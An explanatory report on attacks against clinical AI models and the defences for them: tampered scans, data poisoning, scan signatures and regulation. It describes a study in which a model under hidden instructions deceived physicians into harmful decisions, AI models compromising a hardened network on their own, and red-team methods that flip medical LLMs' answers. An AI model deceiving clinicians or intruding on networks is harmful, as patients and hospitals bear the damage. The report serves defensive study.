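Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that medical billing gives people a financial reason to fool clinical models. Levy and colleagues suggest other ways to profit. A person claiming compensation for a lost sense of taste could add a lesion to a brain MRI as proof. An extortionist could alter an unknown number of scans and refuse to restore them until the hospital pays. Abtahi and colleagues also consider attackers who want to sabotage a rival institution or harm a particular group of patients.

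In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues used an image generator to remove signs of disease from CT scans, and the altered scans deceived both radiologists and AI screening tools, according to *Information Hiding in the DICOM Message Service and Upper Layer Service*. Diagnostic Imaging's *Avoiding Hacked DICOM Images* adds that an attacker could also insert signs of disease, and could alter a scan on its way from the scanner to the hospital's image archive. Unlike a typical adversarial example, these scans showed anatomy the patient did not have.

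Attacks on hospital networks are common. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) cites 309 cybersecurity incidents that the European Commission reported in the health sector in 2023. In 2024, ransomware attacks on two US companies, Ascension Health and Change Healthcare, forced hospitals to cancel procedures, divert ambulances and return to handwritten records. In October 2026, the UK's AI minister warned that Britain was likely to suffer a major attack similar to a recent healthcare breach in Australia (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

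The incidents that Yaben and colleagues describe involved disruption and stolen records, not altered diagnoses. Abtahi and colleagues describe their poisoning scenarios as projections, not documented incidents. Diagnostic Imaging reported in about 2020 that nobody had yet carried out an attack aimed at medical imaging, but that report is now old.

How much does a lack of reports show? A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, whereas someone who changes a diagnosis for insurance money wants nobody to notice. If investigators recognise and report a share q of incidents, the chance that n separate incidents produce no report at all is

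(1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 50%, five incidents have a 97% chance of producing at least one report. If q is 5%, it takes 58 incidents to raise that chance to about 95%. Nobody knows q, but it is probably low, because Abtahi and colleagues find that most healthcare AI gets only limited security evaluation. The lack of reports is therefore reasonable evidence against crude, large-scale manipulation, which would lower accuracy enough for staff to notice, but weak evidence against rare, targeted attacks.

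Decoy servers provide some evidence about what attackers try. For *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) ran one for nine months and logged 3,425 requests that used the protocol for medical images. Of these, 87.36% were only checks that the server was working and 12.35% were searches for records, leaving about ten of any other kind. However, nothing about the decoy suggested it belonged to a hospital. Yaben and colleagues also ran decoys and suspect that skilled attackers recognised them and left. A decoy on the internet also can't detect an employee who misuses a password.

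### Protecting the route to the model

Levy and colleagues argue that medicine has an advantage over most other uses of image recognition. Someone who wants to fool a face recognition system supplies the face, but a hospital takes its own scans, stores them and passes them to the model. If the hospital can keep attackers away from the scans throughout this process, the attackers can't turn them into adversarial examples, however fragile the model is.

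Protecting the route changes neither the model nor a genuine scan, so it does not lower clean accuracy. L is therefore zero in the break-even formula, and any gain is worth having, however rare attacks are. The measures still cost money and take staff time. They could also deny some patients the model's help if software withholds genuine scans that fail a check.

The first step is to limit who can change what. *Cybersecurity in PACS and Medical Imaging* (Eichelberg, Kleber and Kämmerer, 2020) reviews the usual recommendations, which include giving users only the permissions their work requires, separating medical devices from office computers on the network, and logging who did what. For a clinical model, the most sensitive permissions are those to alter a stored scan, write in a record the model reads, add training cases or replace the weights. Imaging was slow to adopt such controls. Until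 2004, the technical standard for medical images had no way for a workstation to send the archive the identity of the user requesting an image.

Permissions can't stop the technician in Abtahi and colleagues' threat model, because adding images is part of the technician's job. But they can leave a record of which images the technician added, which would help a developer remove those images later.

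Such a record is part of an image's provenance, meaning where it came from and who has handled it since. *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* (2025) describes how image collections calculate a hash of each file on arrival and recalculate it regularly to detect later changes. But a file poisoned before it arrives will pass every check. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* (2026) proposes stricter checks when a chest X-ray enters a collection. One model is used to check its technical quality and another to check whether it is synthetic. Even if the X-ray passes both, the claim about how it was acquired stays unverified until a provenance registry confirms it. This should make it harder to add fake scans, but it would not catch a genuine scan with a false diagnosis.

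### How a signature on a scan works

A stored hash protects against accidents better than against attackers, because someone who can change a file may also be able to replace its hash. A digital signature solves this problem with a pair of keys. The scanner keeps the private key secret, and anyone may have the public key. DICOM (Digital Imaging and Communications in Medicine), the standard for medical image files, has included signatures since 2001. Based on the descriptions by Levy and colleagues and Eichelberg and colleagues, the process has four steps:

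1. The scanner calculates the hash of the image file x, m = H(x).
2. It encrypts m with its private key. The result is the signature, which it puts in the file's header along with a certificate identifying the signer.
3. The file travels to the archive and then to the computer that runs the model, with the signature inside it.
4. Before the model reads the file it has received, x′, software decrypts the signature with the public key to recover m. It then calculates H(x′). If the two hashes match, the signed data have not changed since the scanner signed them.

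Any change to the signed data alters the hash, so the check catches subtle attacks as easily as obvious ones. It also works when the attacker knows everything about it except the private key, whereas most of the image defences described earlier failed against attackers who knew how they worked. However, the check depends on a secure hash function. DICOM (2026) still allows MD5 for some signatures, and *Toward AI-Ready Medical Imaging Data* describes MD5 as less secure than the newer SHA-256.

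A technician or physician can also sign a scan when approving it, which lets the hospital check later that the pixels are the ones they saw. If the model then reads the same signed image, the hospital knows that any disagreement between the person and the model does not come from a change made to the image in between.

A signature shows where a file came from and that the signed parts are unchanged. It does not show that the contents are true:

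| What someone does | Does checking the scanner's signature reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Alters the pixels in the archive | Yes |
| Puts another patient's name on the scan | Only if the signature covers the name |
| Removes the signature | Only if the software knows the scan should have one |
| Alters the image inside the scanner before it signs | No |
| Attaches a false diagnosis to a genuine training scan | No |
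| Writes a false note in the patient's record | No |

The case in the second row arises because the DICOM standard lets the signer choose which parts of the file the hash covers. To address the last row, a hospital could require staff to sign their notes. Signatures would identify the author and might deter some people, but a false note from an authorised user would still have a valid signature.

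Many models read a resized or cropped copy of the scan, which would not match the original scan's signature. The software therefore has to check the signature on the original first, then make the copy on a computer the attacker can't reach.

Watermarks hide information in the pixels, which makes them harder to remove than signatures but degrades the image. Eichelberg and colleagues also warn that a network trained on a mixture of marked and unmarked scans might learn to recognise the watermark instead of the disease. Watermarks could therefore lower clean accuracy, whereas signatures do not.

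### Do hospitals sign and check their scans?

Signatures appear to be rare, although the evidence is mostly old. In 2007, *DICOM Structured Reporting and Cancer Clinical Trials Results* attributed slow adoption to the lack of a widely used system for verifying keys. In 2020, Eichelberg and colleagues reported that most scanners did not support signatures. As a workaround, they mention placing a small computer beside the scanner to sign each image on its way to the archive, which leaves only the short link between the two devices unprotected. *Cybersecurity Challenges for PACS and Medical Imaging* also found that many available protections for image archives were not commonly used. In 2022, Levy and colleagues knew of some scanners that could sign images. None of these publications reports how many hospitals use signatures, and practice may have improved since.

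The DICOM standard still doesn't require anyone to use its security features. Brüggemann and colleagues point out that manufacturers can leave them all out and hospitals can ignore the ones they have. Even software that claims to follow the DICOM rules for signatures has to validate them only "wherever possible". Signing helps only if the program that runs the model checks the signatures.

When only some scanners sign their images, attackers can also delete the signature from an altered scan and pass it off as one from a scanner that doesn't sign. A hospital could keep a list of the scanners that do sign and treat any unsigned image from them as suspicious. The radiologist Benoit Desjardins told Diagnostic Imaging that, in the longer term, buyers should write security features into purchase contracts, because manufacturers have little incentive to include features that nobody requests.

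### How closed are hospital networks?

Many systems are far less secure than the hardened network that Levy and colleagues expected would keep attackers from reaching the scans. When Brüggemann and colleagues scanned the internet in October 2025, they found 2,841 healthcare services with authentication flaws, including 1,780 that handled medical images. In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues counted 3,979 imaging services that accepted connections with no authentication or encryption, after filtering out decoys and other false positives. About half of those services showed no sign of maintenance over five months.

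The second count may be higher because Yaben and colleagues ran only a basic connection test and did not check whether a service would release patient records. Neither figure gives the share of hospitals affected, since some of the servers may belong to small clinics or research institutions. But anyone who can add or change files on such a server could tamper with them before they reach the model.

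In a simulation, AI models have taken over even a well-secured network. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, describes the test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The simulated company network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. No person helped the models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

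With twelve successes in twelve runs, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, which is still high. However, the conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Individual computers had automated protection, but no security team was watching the network or responding. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems they should have had to break into first, although they still had no login details.

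The extra access makes the test less informative about attackers who start from outside. This matters less for a hospital worried about insiders, since employees already have this kind of access and usually a password too. The lack of a security team is a bigger limitation, because a hospital that monitors its network day and night might have stopped the intrusion. But a real hospital could be easier to attack in some ways, since the simulated network was small and had no real users or old equipment.

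Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. According to Help Net Security, he expects openly available models to have similar abilities during 2027, and advises organisations to review any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier. Levy and colleagues made their argument in 2022, before these developments. A closed network still makes a hospital's model harder to attack than one that anyone can send images to, but it no longer justifies leaving the model undefended.

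Hospitals will find it difficult to follow the NCSC's advice to fix known software flaws within hours, because guidance quoted by Eichelberg and colleagues instructs health IT staff to test every update thoroughly before installing it. Adding AI can also create more places to attack, and the NCSC lists hospitals among the organisations where this has happened, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

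Signatures would be especially useful after a break-in. An intruder who controls the image archive can change its scans but can't sign the altered versions without the scanner's private key. This protection works only if the key stays inside the scanner and the program that checks signatures runs on a computer the intruder doesn't control.

### Would the clinician notice?

If altered data reach the model, a doctor usually still decides what to do with its answer. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well this safeguard works when the model itself is hostile. They recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries, all with expertise in neurocritical care (intensive care for serious brain conditions). The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases while consulting a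 conversational model.

Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. One told it to steer the physician towards the correct options and the other towards harmful ones, both of which experts had agreed on. The experiment covered 2,485 decisions:

| Result | Model told to help | Model told to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
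| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of the 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with the hostile model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

This attacker had more control than most. The model was explicitly instructed to mislead physicians and could keep doing so throughout a conversation, while someone who plants a false note in a record controls only that text. The physicians also could not examine the patients. Both conditions involved a model, so the comparison doesn't show how well the physicians would have decided alone, and part of the fall from 83% may come from losing good advice. Even so, the rise in harmful decisions from 2% to 49% is far too large for a hospital to rely on doctors' final judgment alone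 as a defence.

A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the model's answer is much better placed to notice a wrong answer than Barrit and colleagues' physicians, who worked out their decisions with the model that was misleading them. The radiologist forms an opinion from the image, and a tiny change to each pixel does not affect what the radiologist sees. Even the changes that Pal and colleagues generated usually left the clinician's reading the same.

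Suppose an attack makes a model miss all of 100 tumours, and a radiologist working alone would miss 10 of them (the numbers are invented). If the radiologist reads the scans first and sticks to that reading, 10 tumours go unnoticed. If the radiologist sees the model's answers first and defers to them on half of the other 90 tumours, 55 go unnoticed.

Independent reading takes time that the model might have saved, and it helps only if somebody reads the scan soon enough. If the model decides which scans are urgent, a manipulated answer can delay treatment before any radiologist sees the image. Independent reading also gives little protection against forgeries like those of Mirsky and colleagues, which alter the visible anatomy.

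Diagnostic Imaging suggests checking a suspected forgery by seeing whether the finding also appears in other views of the same scan, in earlier images and in the patient's history. Earlier images are probably a stronger check than other views. Software calculates the side and front views of a CT scan from the same three-dimensional data, so a forger who alters those data consistently will change every view.

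### Comparing independent models

A hospital could also treat disagreement between several models as a warning that training data has been poisoned, an idea that Abtahi and colleagues propose but that remains untested. For transplants, they outline a version in which a committee would compare a learned model with clinical judgement and with MELD, a standard score for the severity of liver disease. They have not assessed what these comparisons would cost.

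The alarm works only if the models make different mistakes, but different mistakes also cause false alarms. Take two models that answer a yes-or-no question and are each right on 93.5% of untouched scans, like the invented pneumonia model at the start. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on

2 × 0.935 × 0.065 ≈ 12.2%

of scans. At 100,000 scans a year, that is about 12,000 disagreements, four times as many alarms as the noise detector would raise. Models that share most of their errors would disagree less often, but the same attack would be more likely to fool them all. If attacks carried over as often as the 81% in Curl and colleagues' tests, a second model of the same general type would expose only about one attack in five.

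Even models from different companies may share a weakness if their developers started from the same public images or networks, or if the models are given the same false text, as the AI "clinicians" were in Sakib and colleagues' tests. Comparing successive versions of one model will miss faults carried over from the oldest version, and it will flag improvements as disagreements.

Comparing methods should be more useful when they depend on different evidence. MELD applies a fixed formula to a few blood test results, so nobody can corrupt it by altering the past transplant records that a learned model trains on. A false blood result could still mislead both MELD and the learned model.

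## Can a defence keep up with new attacks once the model is in use?

A defence can keep up with new attacks only if people keep updating it, and every update puts ordinary patients at some risk. A lower alarm threshold or a retrained model may stop the latest attack but also miss more pneumonia. Someone therefore has to recheck clinical performance before each release, a delay that attackers don't face. Most of the evidence on how well updating works is indirect, from tests of undefended models or research on protecting hospital networks.

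### The update cycle

Suppose a hospital uses a detector that flags suspicious X-rays. Keeping it up to date takes five steps:

1. Staff monitor how often the detector raises an alarm, on which machines and for which groups of patients.
2. When something changes, they investigate whether the cause is an attack or something harmless, such as a new scanner.
3. If it is an attack, engineers update the detector or the model it protects.
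4. The engineers test the new version on untouched scans as well as altered ones.
5. They release the new version if it passes, and roll back to the old one if it causes problems in use.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, covers most of these steps in its guidance on updating AI. In the December 2024 version, the FDA asks manufacturers what would trigger retraining, how they would notice a change in performance for a particular group of patients, and whether they have a plan for rolling back an update.

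Monitoring the number of alarms will not reveal a rare attack. In the earlier example, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska's detector raised about 3,000 false alarms a year. That number could easily vary by 100 either way by chance, so ten altered scans would not be noticeable in the total. Staff are more likely to discover a new attack by checking individual scans, or to hear about it from researchers or another hospital.

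Rolling back has a drawback too, because the attackers already know how to fool the old version. The hospital may have to withhold the model's answers on scans from the affected source until engineers have a better update.

### Adjusting to each patient or retraining over time

Some defences adjust to each input. MedFedPure cleans a brain scan more heavily if it looks more suspicious, and the findings check by Sakib and colleagues removes statements from only some patient records. The rule for these adjustments does not change between patients, so a developer can test it thoroughly before release. However, the defence does not adapt after an attack gets through, so an attacker who finds a weakness can keep using it.

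Retraining can fix a weakness that nobody foresaw, but it also changes how the model makes decisions, so test results for the old version no longer describe the new one. A manufacturer that retrains a model every month needs twelve sets of clinical results a year.

Software can also retrain a model automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The FDA is willing to consider plans for this and suggests that manufacturers limit how far automatic updates can go. Updates can also differ between hospitals, and good results at one are then weak evidence about the version used at another.

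### How an update can make things worse

Engineers can easily mistake false alarms for attacks. Since nearly all flagged scans are genuine, a detector retrained to treat them all as attacks would mostly learn to recognise unusual patients. If people with pacemakers had set off many of the false alarms, the retrained detector would flag them even more often, adding more mislabelled scans to the next round of retraining.

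Leaving all flagged scans out of the diagnostic model's training data could cause a similar feedback loop. The model would be trained on fewer unusual patients and become less reliable on them, and a detector that looks for unusual activity inside the model might then flag their scans even more often. Using only confirmed cases of tampering as examples of attacks would be safer. But a hospital might confirm fewer than ten a year, so engineers would have to add simulated attacks, which may not resemble the real ones.

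Retraining can also make a model forget clinical skills, a problem that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers train a model only on newly attacked images, the algorithm changes the weights to reduce the loss on those images, and nothing preserves what the model learned before. The usual remedy is to include some of the original images, so that training minimises

L_old(θ) + λ × L_new(θ)

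where θ stands for the weights, L_old is the average loss on the original images, L_new is the average loss on the new ones, and λ sets how much the new ones count. This protects only the skills that the original images exercise. Suppose five X-rays in 1,000 show a collapsed lung, and the model's sensitivity for that condition drops from 80% to 40%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.2 points, so a test that reports a single figure would probably miss the problem.

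Small losses can also add up. If a manufacturer allows each update to lose up to one point compared with the previous version, twelve monthly updates could lose 12 points in total without any of them failing the test. The FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as the most recent one, which would reveal the decline.

Attackers can also exploit the data that a defence learns from. For example, a detector might reset its threshold every week so that it would have flagged the most suspicious 3% of the last 1,000 scans. If an attacker got 30 extremely suspicious scans into that set, the new threshold would be above the score of every genuine scan, and milder tampering would go undetected. The number of alarms would also drop sharply, so staff should investigate any sudden fall.

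Setting the threshold with a fixed set of verified scans is safer, though engineers must replace the set when the hospital changes its machines. Limiting how far one update can move the threshold would also help. The FDA asks manufacturers how they prevent people from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect a model's performance.

An attacker who controls the update server can send hospitals a different model without having to corrupt the training data. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts update servers as part of the wider medical device system that manufacturers have to consider. Digital signatures can protect updates just as they protect scans, if the hospital's software checks the signatures.

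### A new threshold for an X-ray detector

A manufacturer may learn of a new attack that its detector for manipulated X-rays mostly misses. Lowering the threshold for flagging a scan would catch more of these attacks, but the software withholds the model's answer on every flagged scan, so it would also withhold more correct answers.

Engineers try two lower thresholds on 2,000 untouched X-rays, 200 of which show pneumonia, and on 200 altered ones. None of these X-rays played any part in building or adjusting the detector. The altered ones come from an attacker who knows about the new thresholds, as a convincing test requires. The results, which are invented, are:

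| | Current threshold | Slightly lower | Much lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered X-rays caught, of 200 | 80 | 140 | 180 |
| Untouched X-rays flagged, of 2,000 | 60 | 120 | 300 |
| Pneumonia patients flagged, of 200 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| Pneumonia patients the model correctly reports, of 200 | 152 | 145 | 122 |
| Patients without pneumonia it wrongly reports, of 1,800 | 85 | 80 | 66 |

Before the test, the manufacturer decided that the detector must catch at least 60% of altered X-rays and flag no more than 8% of untouched ones. The model must also report at least 70% of pneumonia patients. The current threshold catches too few altered X-rays. A slightly lower threshold meets all three limits. With it, the detector catches 70% of altered X-rays and flags 6% of untouched ones, and the model reports 72.5% of pneumonia patients. With a much lower threshold, the detector flags 15% of untouched X-rays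 and the model reports only 61% of pneumonia patients.

However, 200 pneumonia patients are too few to justify a release. The 95% margin of error on the 72.5% is

1.96 × √(0.725 × 0.275 / 200) ≈ 6.2 points

so the true figure could be about 66%, well below the limit. Reducing the margin to 2.5 points would take about 1,230 pneumonia patients. If one X-ray in ten shows pneumonia, that means about 12,300 X-rays, or more than six weeks' work for a hospital that takes 100,000 a year. Stored X-rays would be quicker, as long as they came from the machines now in use. Because a new threshold does not change the model's answers, the engineers could also reuse any answers they had saved. A retrained model would have to read every X-ray again.

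The engineers should also check who the flagged patients are. If 12 of the 20 flagged pneumonia patients were children, the average would not show the poor result for children.

Even if the larger test confirms these figures, the new threshold may not be worth using on every scan. With ten attacks of this kind a year, it would catch seven instead of four, but the hospital would have about 3,000 more false alarms, and the model would no longer report about 350 pneumonia patients it now reports correctly. A radiologist would still read their X-rays, but perhaps later. If all the attacks came through one outside clinic, lowering the threshold only for scans from that clinic would make more sense.

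The hospital could then run the new threshold alongside the old one for a few weeks, without letting it affect patients, to see whether it flags as many scans as expected. The hospital should also decide in advance when to go back to the old threshold, for example if the detector flags more than 8% of scans in any week.

### Tests that respond to the model

Engineers also need tests that keep up with attackers. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, used AI agents that attack medical language models and change tactics when an attack fails. They call the system DAS, for Dynamic, Automatic and Systematic red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). DAS tests models for failures but does not defend them against attacks.

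For each model, the main test used 100 MedQA questions that it had answered correctly. An attacking agent then altered each question using one or more of six methods:

- Replace the correct option with a statement that none of the options is correct.
- Reverse the question, for example by asking which treatments are *not* the best choice.
- Add more wrong options that look plausible.
- Add irrelevant details to the patient's story.
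- Add sentences that favour a wrong answer, such as a claim that colleagues prefer it.
- Insert an impossible measurement, such as a body temperature of 48 °C, with an option to say that the text contains an error.

After each answer, the agent read the conversation so far and chose a method or combination that had not already failed. It stopped when the model made a mistake or after five rounds.

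This test covered 16 models, and the other DAS tests covered 15 of them. The median score on the original exam questions was 86%. Under attack, the median model gave wrong answers to 94% of the questions it had first answered correctly. The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave wrong answers to 69%.

These figures are too high as a measure of how easily an attacker could change a model's diagnosis. Reversing the question was the most effective method, and used alone it worked 60% of the time on average. But the reversed question required the model to select all the other options, and missing one counted as a failure. A model could know the right treatment and still fail because the new task was harder.

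The agent also had several attempts. If each of five rounds had an independent 43% chance of success, at least one would succeed 94% of the time. Physicians checked samples from three of the methods and judged 86% to 97% of the altered questions valid, so faulty questions explain only a small part of the result.

Pan and colleagues also ran a more realistic test on 192 open-ended health questions from HealthBench, for which physicians had written marking criteria. The agent picked a criterion that the model had met and rewrote the question once to make the model break it. This worked an average of 76% of the time against the six best models. OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the original questions but was no more resistant to the rewrites than the other five. This supports Pan and colleagues' main conclusion that a good score on a fixed test does not show that a model is reliable under pressure.

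Another test added one sentence to a clinical note, such as an appeal to a senior colleague's opinion or a mention of a recent case. On average, this changed the model's recommendation 81% of the time. The added sentence is similar to the planted text in patient records, but this test counted any change, whether or not it made the recommendation worse. The questions also gave little clinical information by design, so the models had less basis for keeping their first answer.

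Pan and colleagues came closest to testing a defence in their privacy test. Instructing the models to follow privacy law lowered the share of requests that led to a privacy breach from 86% to 67%. Disguised requests then got past the instruction, raising the overall share to about 91%.

All the models date from August 2024 to June 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. DAS can test newer models without anyone writing new questions, but its main attacking agent also runs on o3, so a fair test of today's models would need a stronger attacker.

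Pan and colleagues warn that developers could overfit to the attacks in DAS, training models to resist those attacks without making them more reliable in general. The wording of each question is new, so a model can't memorise it, but the six attack methods are public. A developer could train a model on thousands of reversed questions and get a much better score, but the model might still be just as vulnerable to a seventh method.

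Pan and colleagues also suggest training the model on the failures, which would make this problem worse if the developer then tested it with the same six methods. It would be better to train on some methods and keep others for deciding whether to release the model. The FDA has a similar concern about clinical test data, and asks manufacturers who reuse a test set how they will avoid learning too much about it.

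### What regulators allow

In the US, a manufacturer generally needs the FDA's permission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The wait could leave hospitals exposed to a known attack. A predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in December 2022, lets the manufacturer get permission in advance for planned changes.

FDA's current guidance on these plans, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and what effect they will have. Brown and Szewczyk explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) that the guidance also sets out when a change still needs a new application.

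The December 2024 version includes examples of what a plan could cover. In one, a manufacturer retrains a patient monitor to raise fewer false alarms. The manufacturer can release the update without a new application if sensitivity stays within an agreed margin of the original device's. Another example is software that looks for misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays. Its plan allows retraining to improve sensitivity, but making the software look for collapsed lungs as well requires a new application. If an update fails its agreed tests, the manufacturer should not release it and should record the failure.

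By analogy, a plan could probably cover a new alarm threshold or retraining on more examples of a known attack, but probably not a new kind of defence, such as a purifier, that the manufacturer had not described beforehand. This limitation is serious because a plan has to be specific, and attackers will look for something it does not cover. None of the FDA's six examples involves an attack, so it is hard to know how flexible reviewers would be.

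The FDA's guidance on device cybersecurity, last revised in February 2026, is also mostly recommendations. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, Congress set binding requirements for "cyber devices" in 2022, and many devices with AI will fall into this category. Manufacturers of cyber devices have to give the FDA their cybersecurity plans and a list of each device's software components.

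The FDA's advice on attacks against AI models is less settled. Its January 2025 draft guidance names data poisoning among the threats, according to Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, still described that guidance as a draft in October 2026. Manufacturers can also consult a 2025 document from AAMI, a US organisation that develops medical device standards. The document lists 15 types of threat to machine learning devices, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*.

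Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to be robust and secure. The measures it mentions include protection against data poisoning and adversarial examples. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must also guard against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later training. However, the EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet apply to medical devices.

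### Evidence from hospitals

The medical defences described in earlier sections were mostly tested on stored images, exam questions or simulated cases. The review by Rajput and colleagues of machine learning for protecting health organisations excludes medical devices and commercial security products, so it provides only indirect evidence about protecting clinical models.

A search up to July 2025 found 10,348 records, of which 45 studies met the criteria. Rajput and colleagues sorted them by the six functions in NIST's framework for managing cybersecurity:

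| Function | Studies |
|---|---|
| Protecting data and systems | 22 |
| Detecting attacks | 13 |
| Identifying risks | 8 |
| Responding to attacks | 2 |
| Recovering from attacks | 0 |
| Governing security | 0 |

The only system in real-world use removed identifying details from patients' notes at a large hospital. This protects privacy but would not stop anyone from manipulating a diagnosis.

One of the two studies on responding to attacks tested software that took under 30 seconds to isolate and replace computers infected with ransomware. Replacing them is arguably a form of recovery, but the review placed each study in only one category, so its count of zero recovery studies may be slightly too low. Still, the studies concentrate on the periods before and during an attack. An updated defence also depends on what happens afterwards, when staff have to restore a safe version and decide who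 can approve the next one.

Many of the studies also used old data or data from outside health care, including network records more than 20 years old. Attackers' methods have changed a great deal since then, so success on these records is weak evidence that a system could keep up with new attacks.

Chang and colleagues surveyed 101 papers from the previous ten years on the security and privacy of clinical models and found gaps in the research. Only 8.2% of the research dealt with attacks on availability. They found no published attacks on AI that guides surgery or controls surgical robots, and only one adversarial attack on a model that tracks the spread of disease.

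Research on defences is just as uneven. Of the 32 defences Chang and colleagues list, 12 protect the integrity of a model's output, and eight of those are for medical images. None of the 12 is for models that summarise clinical notes, assist in surgery or predict a patient's risk of disease. The survey dates from 2024, so it doesn't cover recent work such as the findings check for clinical text.

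A model may be unsafe even if no one has published an attack on it. Chang and colleagues suggest that an attack that works in one area of medicine will probably work in another with similar data and models. To test this, they attacked the image-and-text model BiomedCLIP, using 100 images it had classified correctly. They cut its accuracy on these images to 5%, with full knowledge of the model and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

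Chang and colleagues also point out that a system monitoring critically ill patients must recover quickly from an attack as well as detect it, because switching it off could be as dangerous as a wrong answer. A hospital trial could measure how long recovery takes and what happens to patients in the meantime. But when the survey appeared, widely used guidelines for reporting medical AI research, such as CONSORT-AI for clinical trials, did not require any security analysis. A trial could therefore follow them fully without reporting whether anyone had tested the model against an attack.
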